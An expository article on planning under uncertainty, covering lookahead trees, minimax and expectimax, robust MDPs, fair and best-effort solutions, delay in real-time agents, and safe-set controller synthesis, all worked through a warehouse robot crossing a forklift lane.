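# Planning as a game between an agent and its environment: lookahead trees, Monte Carlo tree search and safety constraints

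## The planning problem and a small example

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, means choosing an action by first working out what might happen after it. A chess program does this when it considers the possible replies to a move, and so does the software of a driverless car about to pull out at a junction. The planner controls only part of what happens next, so its plan has to work whichever move the opponent makes, or whether or not another car brakes.

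One way to handle this is to treat the planner as an agent playing a game against its environment, which is everything outside the planner's control. The environment may consist of weather, a worn brake and a pedestrian looking at a phone. This framing requires only a list of the things that might happen at each point, so the environment doesn't need a mind or a wish to win.

### A robot and a forklift

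Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a lane that a forklift uses. The rules are these:

- The robot is on the near side, in the lane or on the far side. The forklift is 3, 2, 1 or 0 cells from the crossing, or gone.
- The robot moves first in each round. It waits or advances one position.
- The forklift then comes 0, 1 or 2 cells nearer, stopping at 0. From 0, its next move takes it away for good.
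- A robot in the lane with the forklift at 0 is a collision and ends the run. It makes no difference which of them moved last, so driving out in front of a forklift already at the crossing counts too.
- Reaching the far side ends the run at once and earns 10.
- Every round costs 1, including the last.

The quickest crossing therefore takes two rounds and gives a total reward of 10 − 2 = 8. A collision ends the run with no extra penalty, so the robot's total is just the deductions for the rounds played. The rules don't assign probabilities to the forklift's three moves.

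A state describes the agent and its surroundings completely enough to predict what can happen next. Two facts are enough here, so (near, 2) means that the robot is on the near side and the forklift is two cells away. There are fifteen states, and the robot still has a choice in nine of them: five on the near side, and four in the lane with no forklift at the crossing.

The hard part of that definition is completeness. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) included in a chess position not only the places of the pieces but also whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Two boards can look identical but allow different legal moves. The forklift would raise the same problem if it had momentum. If it could not stop in the round after moving two cells, the state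 would have to include speed as well as distance.

Waiting and advancing are the robot's actions, and the forklift's approach is an environment move. Control engineers call these controllable and uncontrollable actions, respectively.

The planner also needs a predictive model, often called a world model, which is anything that gives the possible next states for a given state, action and environment move. The rules above are such a model. For the state (near, 3), the action "advance" and the environment move "two cells nearer", they give (lane, 1). Four rows are enough to show why the starting distance matters.

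| State and action | Forklift comes 0 nearer | 1 nearer | 2 nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (near, 3), wait | (near, 3) | (near, 2) | (near, 1) |
| (near, 3), advance | (lane, 3) | (lane, 2) | (lane, 1) |
| (near, 2), wait | (near, 2) | (near, 1) | (near, 0) |
| (near, 2), advance | (lane, 2) | (lane, 1) | collision |

If the forklift is at 3, the robot can safely cross without waiting. No move by the forklift can reach it in the first round, and in the second round it finishes crossing before the forklift moves. If the forklift is at 2, crossing without waiting is no longer safe.

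Many textbooks write the model with probabilities instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses $p(x' \mid x, u)$, the probability of arriving in state $x'$ after taking action $u$ in state $x$. This requires knowing how likely each outcome is, while the table requires only a list of possible outcomes.

### Why a fixed sequence is not enough

One kind of plan for a run starting at (near, 2) is a list of actions fixed in advance, such as wait, wait, advance, advance. The forklift can stand still through both waits and then come two cells nearer just after the robot enters the lane. Adding more waits doesn't help, because the forklift can stand still through those as well. Every fixed sequence that crosses from (near, 2) therefore fails against some behaviour of the forklift.

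A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In one policy, the robot waits on the near side while the forklift is at 2, 1 or 0, advances from the near side if the forklift is at 3 or gone, and always advances when in the lane. A robot that follows this policy never collides. If the forklift moves two cells in the first round and leaves in the second, the robot crosses in the third and fourth rounds and ends with 10 − 4 = 6.

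Game theorists call a policy a strategy, which Shannon described as "a process for choosing a move in any given position". A strategy can be written as a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. The forklift's dictionary has nine entries, but Shannon considered one for chess and dismissed it because there are roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions.

A policy can beat a fixed plan even when the agent doesn't assume the worst outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-step example with known odds. Going down at the first step earns 20 regardless of what follows. Going up leads to one of two states with equal chance. In one state, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, while in the other these rewards are reversed. An agent that must choose both steps in advance expects 15 from going up, so it goes down and earns 20. With a policy, the agent can observe the state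 before choosing its second step, so it goes up and earns 30 every time.

A common compromise is to plan a fixed sequence of actions, carry out the first, observe the result and plan again. This would fail in the example because the planner would still value "up" at 15, go down, and never reach the place where observing would have helped. The planner has to include the value of being able to react later when it chooses its first action.

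In 1995 Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, made a similar point with clocks. A runner needs $e_1$ seconds to reach a junction, $e_2$ more to reach either of two bridges, and $e_3$ to cross. An opponent has to block one bridge within $d$ seconds of the start. A runner who commits to a bridge early invites the opponent to block that one. A runner who stands at the junction until the block comes down, and then takes the open bridge, can win exactly when

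$$\max(d, e_1) + e_2 + e_3 < c,$$

where $c$ is the time limit. Waiting looks like wasted time in any fixed schedule, yet here it is what wins.

Choosing among policies requires a larger search than choosing among fixed sequences. Over four rounds, the robot has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 fixed sequences to compare. It has 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 policies that assign "wait" or "advance" to each of the nine open states, and far more if the rule may change from round to round. With ten states, ten actions and four rounds from a known start, there are 10<sup>4</sup> sequences and 10<sup>31</sup> policies.

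### Reward, value and horizon

To compare policies a planner needs a score. The reward is what a single round brings: −1 for most rounds here, and 9 for the round that ends on the far side. Value concerns the long run. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of a policy π at step $h$ as the expected total reward from that step to the last one, $H$:

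$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_h + r_{h+1} + \dots + r_H \mid s_h = s\,\right].$$

The expectation averages over whatever is random in the environment, so computing it requires known probabilities. Without them, the policy above has no single value at (near, 2). It earns 6 if the forklift comes straight through and leaves, 5 if the forklift first stands still for a round, and a loss that keeps growing if the forklift never moves. A policy's value is therefore defined only under a stated assumption about the environment, such as the worst reply in minimax or an average over the replies in expectimax.

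The planner's horizon is the number of rounds it looks ahead, and a short horizon can badly mislead it. At (near, gone) the way is clear, but a planner with a horizon of one round computes a total of −1 for both waiting and advancing, which gives it no reason to prefer either. A horizon of two rounds is long enough to include the 8.

The problem is worse at (near, 0). The sensible plan is to let the forklift leave and then cross, which earns 10 − 3 = 7 but takes three rounds. A planner that maximised reward over only two rounds would drive into the forklift instead, because the collision ends the run after one round with a total of −1, while waiting for both rounds gives −2.

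### Two kinds of goal

A longer horizon fixes that particular mistake, but it still seems odd for avoiding a crash to depend on the result of a calculation. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) instead separates two kinds of goal. An invariant goal must hold at every moment, such as never colliding or never overdrawing an account. A transient goal is a target to reach once and then set aside, such as parking the car or charging the battery to 80%.

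A robot whose only goal is to avoid collisions can succeed by standing on the near side forever. If its only goal is to reach the far side, it can set off at (near, 2), even though one of the forklift's three possible replies leads to a collision. Sifakis concludes that an agent has to pursue both kinds of goal together.

The 1995 paper, which he co-authored, defines the distinction precisely. Given a set F of good states, a controller may have to ensure that the system always remains in F or that it eventually visits F. For the forklift, F is every state except the collision in the "always" case, and the far side in the "eventually" case.

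### The tree and the subtree

Sifakis's formulation of planning combines these pieces in a tree. The root is the present state, with a branch for every action the agent could take. Each of those branches then splits into one branch for every move the environment could make in reply. The agent's actions and the environment's moves continue to alternate down to the horizon. Sifakis calls this a prediction tree, but the more general name is lookahead tree.

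The planner must then find a subtree in which the agent's actions preserve the invariant goals whatever the environment does, and in which the transient goals remain achievable. The agent carries out the first action, observes what happened, and plans again from the new state. Sifakis argues that today's language-model planners and reinforcement learning do not meet this requirement, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

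A plan is a subtree rather than the single best path through the tree because the agent can rule out its own moves but not the environment's. Tripakis and Altisen (1999) describe this for graphs in *On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Dense-Time Systems*. A strategy for an invariant goal contains only safe nodes, and at each node it keeps every uncontrollable successor and at least one controllable successor.

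The last two rows of the table show how the rule applies at (near, 2). One possible reply to "advance" is a collision. Because the robot can't remove that reply, it has to remove the action. "Wait" remains, along with all three of its replies, and each resulting state must then pass the same test.

Sifakis asks the planner to maintain the possibility of achieving transient goals, which is weaker than guaranteeing them. Maler and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the controller has to force a visit to the target. The robot can meet this stricter standard from (near, 3) by advancing twice. No policy can meet it from (near, 2), since the forklift may stay at 2 indefinitely, in which case the robot can never safely set off. The robot can still meet the weaker standard there, because at every stage some sequence of events leads across, but it could do so indefinitely without reaching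 the target. Which standard suits a real machine probably depends on whether its designers can rule out a forklift that never moves.

Alternating moves are also a simplification, and Sifakis concedes that real interactions are rarely ordered or synchronised. A forklift, for example, may move before the robot has finished its turn. Work in the 1990s had already addressed this problem. In the timed games of Maler and colleagues, the environment may act at any moment while the controller is waiting, and Tripakis and Altisen assume that the environment can act first when both sides could move. The crossing example keeps strict turns so that the arithmetic can be done by hand.

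### Where the game came from

The idea of growing a tree of alternating moves and reasoning backward from its ends dates at least to Shannon's chess paper. He wrote that a machine could in principle consider all its moves, then all the opponent's replies, and so on to the end of every line, and work backward to find out whether it can force a win. There are far too many lines to do this in practice. He also recalled a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which implemented a small policy for playing king and rook against king and forced checkmate however its human opponent replied.

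The idea of playing against an indifferent opponent comes from statistics rather than from games like chess, where the opponent is trying to win. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Abraham Wald (1950) described the statistician's problem as a two-player game, a connection he dated to his own work of 1945. Nature picks the true probability distribution, and the experimenter picks a rule for deciding from the data and bears the resulting risk. Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" that risk, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did, since Nature's choice is unknown.

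By the following year, the phrase was the title of a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which compared various criteria for playing such games. In *Games and Complexity* (1998), a survey from theoretical computer science, a game against nature is instead one in which the second player picks its moves by tossing fair coins. The name thus covers both an opponent that picks the moves most harmful to the agent and one that has no aim, and a plan that suits one can be poor against the other.

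## Choosing what the environment is allowed to do

The rules of the crossing list what the forklift may do in each round, but not whether it moves at random, follows a schedule or comes at the robot on purpose. Each assumption gives a different equation for value, and at (near, 2) the equations don't all lead to the same action.

### An adversary

The most pessimistic assumption is that the environment always makes the move that is worst for the agent. Write $f(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the environment replies with $e$, and $r(s,a,e)$ for that round's reward. The value of a state is then

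$$V(s) = \max_a \min_e \left[\, r(s,a,e) + V(f(s,a,e)) \,\right],$$

with $V = 0$ once the run has ended. This is minimax. It needs no probabilities, and it comes with a guarantee: the agent gets at least $V(s)$ whatever the environment does, provided that the list of possible moves is complete.

At (near, 2), the forklift's worst reply to "advance" is a two-cell move, which ends the run with a total of −1. Its worst reply to "wait" is to stand still, which subtracts 1 from the total and leaves the robot where it was. Waiting $n$ rounds and then advancing therefore guarantees only −$n$ − 1. Waiting until the forklift has gone guarantees no minimum total, since it may never go. The minimax choice is to advance immediately, even though the worst case is a crash.

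This happens because the scoring has no penalty for a collision. Treating "never collide" as an invariant goal removes "advance" from the robot's options. The robot is then safe, but there is still no policy that guarantees it will arrive.

A slightly weaker opponent restores the guarantee. Suppose the forklift can't stand still for more than two rounds in a row. Its slowest approach is to stand still twice, move one cell, stand still twice more, move one cell, and then leave, which takes seven rounds. The robot crosses in the eighth and ninth rounds and ends with 10 − 9 = 1. The state would also have to record how many rounds in a row the forklift has stood still.

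### Chance with known probabilities

If the environment has no aim and its habits are known, the minimum gives way to an average:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_e P(e \mid s,a) \left[\, r(s,a,e) + V(f(s,a,e)) \,\right].$$

This is expectimax, and a planning problem of this form is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

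Suppose that records of the lane show the forklift moving 0, 1 and 2 cells with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the robot advances from (near, 2), it collides with probability 0.1 and otherwise crosses in two rounds for a total of 8:

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 7.1.$$

To value the policy of waiting until the forklift has gone, let $W_d$ be its value with the forklift at distance $d$. Once the forklift has gone, the robot crosses for 8. At distance 0 it waits one round first, so $W_0 = 7$. The other two values follow from the possible moves:

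$$W_1 = -1 + 0.6\,W_1 + 0.4 \times 7, \quad \text{so } W_1 = 1.8 / 0.4 = 4.5,$$

$$W_2 = -1 + 0.6\,W_2 + 0.3 \times 4.5 + 0.1 \times 7, \quad \text{so } W_2 = 1.05 / 0.4 = 2.625.$$

Waiting carries no risk, but the robot has to wait 5.375 rounds on average before it can set off. An expectimax planner therefore advances, and one run in ten ends in a collision. At (near, 1) the same planner waits, because advancing there is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 = 4.4 and waiting is worth 4.5. A slightly slower forklift would reverse this choice.

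Averaging over outcomes suits tasks that the agent repeats many times, with plenty of data and tolerable losses, but it is much less suitable when the agent could collide with a person.

### Probabilities known only within bounds

Records of a lane are finite, so the probabilities drawn from them are estimates. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey a model built for this case. A robust MDP replaces the single distribution for each state and action with a set of distributions, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, from which a second player called nature picks the worst:

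$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the round and $s'$ is a possible next state. If the set holds one distribution, the problem is an ordinary MDP. If it holds every distribution over the possible replies, nature puts all the weight on the worst reply and the result is minimax. The size of the set determines how pessimistic the planner is.

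Suppose the records only support ranges of probability: 0.5 to 0.8 for standing still, 0.1 to 0.4 for moving one cell and 0.05 to 0.2 for moving two. Suilen and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding nature's choice within such ranges. It sorts the next states from worst to best and gives each its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability from the worst state upwards, up to each state's upper bound, until none is left.

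If the robot advances, the worst next state is the collision, which gets probability 0.2, so advancing is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 = 6.2. If the robot waits, the worst outcome is that the forklift stands still, so nature picks the probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The equations above then give $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = -1.75$.

| Assumption about the forklift | Advance at once | Wait until it has gone |
|---|---|---|
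| Makes the worst move | −1 | no lower limit |
| Makes the worst move, but stands still at most twice in a row | −1 | 1 |
| Moves with known probabilities | 7.1 | 2.625 |
| Moves with the worst probabilities within the ranges | 6.2 | −1.75 |

Judged by reward alone, waiting is the better choice only in the second row. Assuming the worst about the forklift doesn't necessarily make the planner cautious, because the worst case also includes a very long wait. If the designer wants no collisions, the planner needs a separate requirement for that under any of these assumptions.

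In the last row, nature used a fast forklift against one policy and a slow one against the other. The equation also lets nature switch between them within a run, slowing the forklift while the robot waits and speeding it up when the robot advances. A set that allows this is called rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. A real forklift has one driver with consistent habits, so a rectangular set can overstate the danger.

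A more realistic set is harder to compute with. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that when the environment's choices in different states can depend on each other, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Memory also becomes useful when nature has to commit to a choice. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1, the other to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. Nature decides once, before play begins, which action is the good one. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, its expected total is about 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action, sees whether it gets the reward, and then sticks or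 switches gets about 4.29. Similarly, a robot could watch this particular forklift for a few rounds and narrow its ranges.

### When a plan counts as a solution

Much of planning theory leaves out rewards and only asks whether the agent reaches its goal. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, set out the two standard answers for an agent that can see the whole state but not which outcome its next action will have:

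- A policy is a strong solution if every run that can occur under it reaches the goal.
- A policy is a strong cyclic solution if the goal stays reachable under it from every state that it can lead to.

Advancing twice from (near, 3) is a strong solution, while waiting at (near, 2) until the forklift has gone is only a strong cyclic one. Advancing from (near, 2) is neither, because it can end in a collision, from which the agent cannot reach the far side.

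Strong solutions are the right ones to look for when the environment is an adversary. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that strong cyclic solutions are right when the environment is fair. An environment is fair if, whenever a state comes up infinitely often in a run, each of its possible outcomes follows it infinitely often too, so a fair forklift can stand still for a long time but not forever.

Fixed probabilities have the same effect. With the numbers above, the forklift stands still ten times in a row with probability 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it stands still forever is zero. According to *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), the random and logical versions of fairness are interchangeable when the goal is to reach a target. A designer can therefore use a strong cyclic policy without knowing the probabilities,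 as long as none of them is zero. If the forklift's battery is flat, the fairness assumption is false and the robot waits forever.

*Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) introduces "dual" planning, in which the designer marks some actions as fair and the rest as adversarial. Its test problem has two agents on a narrow grid, where the adversary moves up to one cell each turn. For the crossing, it would make sense to mark "wait" as fair, because the forklift will move on eventually, and "advance" as adversarial, because the forklift may come at the worst moment. Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditions, so a designer could specify that the driver will move on provided the robot doesn't keep signalling for a stop.

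When no strong solution exists and fairness is too much to assume, the agent can use a best-effort solution, which always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) defines this as a policy that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. When strong solutions exist, the best-effort solutions are exactly the strong ones.

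One example is a robot building an arch from blocks that a person can also move. The person can always take the arch apart, so no policy guarantees that the robot will finish, but the robot can still succeed if the person helps or makes a mistake.

Best-effort is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. If the goal is to reach the far side from (near, 2), waiting until the forklift has gone and advancing at once are both best-effort solutions. Neither policy dominates the other, because a forklift might let through a robot that sets off immediately and stall forever in front of one that waits, or it might do the reverse. Adding "without a collision" to the goal changes nothing, because a collision already prevents arrival. Safety therefore has to be a separate goal that takes priority over reaching the far side.

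*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) provides a way to do this. The designer lists goals in tiers, each harder than the last. At every point, the policy guarantees as many tiers as it can and keeps as many of the others as possible within reach. If the lower tier is "no collision" and the upper tier is "no collision, and arrival", the robot waits at (near, 2). Once the forklift reaches the crossing, the robot can guarantee arrival by waiting one more round, so the policy must guarantee it.

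This is close to the subtree that Sifakis asks planners to find. But runs in the 2025 paper must end, so the robot would also need a point at which it gives up.

### Other agents with goals of their own

A forklift driver wants to get through the crossing and has good reason to avoid a crash, so the driver is usually neither an adversary nor a source of random moves.

Lo, Alkoby and Stone, in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, model a robot among pedestrians as a stochastic game, in which every agent has its own rewards and all of them act in each period. If the robot has a prediction $\pi_o$ of how the other agent behaves, its value is

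$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_o(s)} \left[\, r(s,a,b) + V(f(s,a,b)) \,\right],$$

where $b$ is the other agent's action. This is expectimax again, with a prediction about a person in place of the probabilities for the forklift.

A person's behaviour depends on what they expect the robot to do. Lo and colleagues treat two agents on crossing paths as players in a game of Chicken, in which each prefers that the other give way and both do worst if neither does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the robot yields and another in which the person does, so finding the equilibria doesn't settle who goes first.

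Planners for driverless cars face the same uncertainty about intentions. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one planner that treats the interaction between drivers with unknown intentions as a single game and computes an equilibrium for it. Another prepares for the worst move by a road user who may be hidden from view.

A robot that wrongly expects the worst from everyone slows down early, takes wide detours or stops altogether in a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing-robot problem. If it wrongly expects people to cooperate, it has to brake hard when someone doesn't.

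Lo and colleagues try to avoid both by using the average predicted behaviour for most of the lookahead and the worst case only in the final period, when a collision could happen. They tested their planner in simulation from 100 starting positions. Its model assumed that pedestrians yield whenever they would arrive after the robot. The simulations included pedestrians who behaved this way, others who always yielded, and others who expected the robot to yield.

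The planner had no collisions with any of the pedestrians, but the aggressive ones often forced it to slow down. *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, a follow-up by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, compared a similar planner with one that expected everyone to cooperate. Their planner prevented 55% of the unanticipated stops, again without a collision.

These results support assuming the worst case only when it matters, but they don't show that the planner would be safe on a real pavement. Both studies exclude people who deliberately block the robot, and the safety guarantee in the first depends on an accurate model of what people might do, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Minimax has the same weakness, since it protects only against moves that the model allows the environment to make.

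### Who moves when

Minimax and the robust equation both let the environment reply after seeing the agent's action, so Sifakis's objection that real interactions are rarely ordered or synchronised applies directly to both. For example, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) models an underwater robot and a fish as taking turns, though it acknowledges that the real game is continuous and that both may move at once.

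If two opponents move at the same time, neither can react to the other's current move, so it can pay to be unpredictable. The agent chooses a probability distribution σ over its actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{\sigma} \min_{e} \sum_a \sigma(a) \left[\, r(s,a,e) + V(f(s,a,e)) \,\right].$$

*Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) and *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describe such games as stacked matrix games. Every state has a table with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Each cell either ends the game with a payoff or leads to another table. A planner can solve the tables from the last back to the first.

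Suilen and colleagues give an example of how much the order of moves can matter. Nature chooses a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a higher value makes one of the agent's two actions worse and the other better. If nature sees the agent's action before choosing, it can limit the agent to a payoff of 55. If it doesn't, its best choice is 0.5 and the agent gets 75, which the agent can guarantee by tossing a coin to pick its action.

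Choosing randomly doesn't help with an invariant goal, however. A robot that randomises between waiting and advancing at (near, 2) collides less often than one that always advances, but it can still collide. Letting the environment move second is therefore a harmless simplification for invariant goals.

Turn-taking can produce unsafe predictions about people. Lo and colleagues object that it treats pedestrians as if they already knew what the robot was about to do. A planner built this way may assume that someone will step aside before they have had a chance to notice the robot.

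### Delay and thinking time

Real machines also act with a delay. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robots that manipulate objects, states that, in general, if choosing an action takes time δ, the action at time $t$ can't depend on anything observed after $t - δ$.

Suppose that the crossing robot's decisions take effect one round late. If it decides to advance at (near, 3), the forklift gets a free move before the robot enters the lane. From there the robot can be hit if the forklift has come to 2 or 1, so the chance of a collision rises from zero to

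$$0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.07.$$

At (near, 2) it rises from 10% to 28%, so a start that was safe is now unsafe, although the forklift has not changed. At (near, 0), however, the robot can now decide to advance immediately, because the forklift will have left by the time the robot moves.

The standard way to handle a fixed delay is to add the pending action to the state. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) credits this to Ramstedt and Pal, who in 2019 formalised planning with a delay of exactly one step. The state (near, 3) splits into one version with "wait" pending and another with "advance" pending. Play then proceeds in ordinary turns, and the earlier equations apply again.

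The delay can vary, because a planner that searches longer answers later. Many tests don't measure the effect of this delay because they pause the environment while the agent plans. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) points out that pausing a game this way makes it turn-based, and cites a 2025 comparison in which vision-language models scored higher on paused games than when the same games ran in real time.

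In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play versions of Frogger and Snake that waited for its moves. They then let the games advance after a set number of tokens, the word fragments the model generates as it reasons, without waiting for a move. When the games advanced every 50 tokens, the agent lost at least 97% of its reward.

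Three remedies, added one at a time, each raised the agent's reward on Snake. At the same speed, the original agent earned 0.02 on the kinds of task used in training. Training in a game that didn't pause raised this to 0.55. Showing the model new positions while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.60, and starting with a slow game and gradually speeding it up raised it to 0.85. With all three remedies, the agent scored only 0.60 on a task left out of training.

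Another remedy is to let the agent keep acting while it plans. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), a fast module carries out a stored plan while a slower one monitors for changes and sends corrections. Muppidi and colleagues apply the same idea to Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by repeated simulation. A fast "reflex" policy supplies an action in every frame while the search runs for up to four frames. The search accounts for these actions, so it plans from the position the game should have reached by the time the search finishes.

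A small network decides how long to search at each point. In Pac-Man, it chose short searches when a ghost was close and longer ones when none was. It beat the best fixed search length in all five games tested. It scored 45.6 against 27.6 in Tetris, and the gain was about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake. The trained system also worked when the game and the search ran on separate processors, with neither waiting for the other.

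These experiments answer part of Sifakis's objection. A lookahead tree can handle an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks, if each round represents one clock tick and the agent has a default action for the ticks it spends thinking. But Muppidi and colleagues relied on a perfect simulator to predict the game's state at the end of the search. A robot with a poor model of the forklift would start its search from the wrong state.

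## Solving the game exactly when the states can be listed

If a problem has few enough states to list, a planner can work out before the run starts what it can guarantee from each state. This requires only the list and the predictive model, without probabilities. If the calculation finds no guarantee for a state, no policy can provide one from that state, however much of the past it remembers.

### Finding the safe set

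For an invariant goal, the planner starts with the set of all states that aren't themselves failures. It deletes a state if every action there has at least one environment move that leads outside the set. A deletion can cause a state that passed this test earlier to fail it later, so the planner keeps going through the set until a complete pass deletes nothing. The remaining states form the safe set.

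Maler and colleagues write this with an operation on sets of states. The controllable predecessors of a set $X$ are the states from which the agent can be sure of landing in $X$ one round later:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(X) = \{\, s : \text{some action } a \text{ gives } f(s,a,e) \in X \text{ for every environment move } e \,\}.$$

If $F$ is the set of good states, the calculation is

$$S_0 = F, \qquad S_{k+1} = F \cap \mathrm{Pre}(S_k).$$

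$S_k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay in $F$ for at least $k$ more rounds. These sets never grow as $k$ increases, and a finite set can only shrink finitely many times, so eventually $S_{k+1} = S_k$. From every state in that final set, the agent has an action that keeps it in the set whichever state comes next, so it can stay there forever.

In the crossing example, $F$ contains fourteen of the fifteen states, including those on the far side, where the run ends. The first pass deletes nothing, because the robot can always wait on the near side, and from the lane it can leave before the forklift moves. In each safe state, the planner then permits every action whose outcomes all lie in the safe set.

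| Robot | Forklift at 3 | at 2 | at 1 | at 0 | gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | wait or advance | wait | wait | wait | wait or advance |
| In the lane | wait or advance | advance | advance | collision | wait or advance |

The near-side row confirms the earlier policy of setting off only when the forklift is at 3 or gone. The robot may even pause in the lane with the forklift at 3, because the forklift can't get closer than 1 in that round.

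Any policy that chooses only actions that this table permits is safe, even if it chooses among them at random. The table can therefore serve as the basis for a shield, which blocks all other actions. The table uses only the present state, and Maler and colleagues show that if any controller can guarantee the goal, one without memory can too.

### What a check one step ahead misses

In this small example, the planner could have produced the same table by checking only whether each action could cause a collision in the current round. That shortcut fails if the lane is wider. Suppose the lane has two cells, so the robot enters the first, moves to the second and then leaves. A forklift at 0 hits the robot in either cell. The game now has twenty states, two of which are collisions.

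The first pass deletes the two states where the robot is in the first lane cell and the forklift is at 2 or 1. From 2, the forklift can hit the robot by moving two cells, whether the robot waits or advances to the second cell. From 1, a one-cell move is enough. The state with the robot in the first lane cell and the forklift at 3 remains, because the robot can move to the second cell and then leave, and the forklift can get no nearer than 1 while the robot is moving there.

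The second pass deletes no more states, so sixteen remain. But advancing from (near, 3) can now lead to a deleted state, so the robot has to wait there too. It may set off only when the forklift has gone.

A one-step check would still let the robot set off at (near, 3), since no forklift move can cause a collision in that round. If the forklift then comes two cells nearer, the robot is in the first lane cell with the forklift at 1, and the check rejects both of its actions because either could lead to a collision. With the probabilities used earlier, a robot that sets off at (near, 3) and keeps going collides 7% of the time. This matches the figure for a one-round delay, which also gave the forklift one extra move.

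Checking two steps ahead would be enough here. In general, the forklift gets $n$ moves while the robot crosses a lane of $n$ cells, so entering with the forklift $d$ cells away is safe only if $d > 2n$. Detecting the danger can require looking $n$ steps ahead. The deletion method doesn't require setting this depth beforehand, because it continues until nothing changes.

### Working backwards from a target

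For a transient goal, the set grows instead. It starts as the target $T$, and each pass adds the states from which the agent can force its way into the set:

$$A_0 = T, \qquad A_{k+1} = T \cup \mathrm{Pre}(A_k).$$

$A_k$ contains the states from which the agent can force arrival within $k$ rounds. Because the list of states is finite, these sets must eventually stop growing. For the original one-cell lane, the computation goes as follows.

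| Pass | States added |
|---|---|
| Start | the five far-side states |
| 1 | in the lane, with the forklift at 3, 2, 1 or gone |
| 2 | (near, 3) and (near, gone) |
| 3 | (near, 0) |
| 4 | none |

Twelve states therefore have a strong solution. The states (near, 2) and (near, 1) never enter the set because the forklift can stand still forever. In the two-cell lane, (near, 3) is also excluded, so the robot can stay safe there but can't be certain of arriving.

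Extracting a controller takes more care than it did for the safe set. At (near, gone), both actions keep the robot among the states from which it can force arrival, but if it always waits, it never arrives. Maler and colleagues avoid this by recording an action for each state when they add it to the set. That action always leads to states added in earlier passes, so the robot makes progress every round.

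To stay safe and also reach a target, the planner first computes the safe set and then grows the target set inside it. Sifakis's weaker requirement, that the target stays achievable, needs a different second stage. The planner keeps the safe states from which some sequence of permitted actions and environment moves leads to the target. It deletes the others, works out the permitted actions again and repeats until there are none left to delete. In the crossing it deletes nothing, since the forklift may always leave. A planner can meet Sifakis's requirement exactly in any problem with few enough states to list.

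Some goals must be met repeatedly, such as returning to a charger. For these, Maler and colleagues put one loop inside another. The inner loop finds the states from which the agent can force one visit to the goal. The outer loop repeats this search, requiring one more visit each time, until the set of states stops shrinking.

### Controller synthesis

Computer scientists call this controller synthesis, or reactive synthesis when the goal is a logical formula. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957 as constructing a circuit from a logical specification. Maler and colleagues credit the first version of their theorem to Büchi and Landweber, and call their own solution for ordinary turn-based games simple "if not new".

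Maler and colleagues' new contribution was to handle systems with clocks, which have infinitely many states because a clock can show infinitely many values. They work with sets of clock readings, each described by comparing clocks, or the differences between pairs of clocks, with whole numbers up to a fixed limit. There are finitely many such sets, and finding the controllable predecessors of one gives another, so the calculation still ends.

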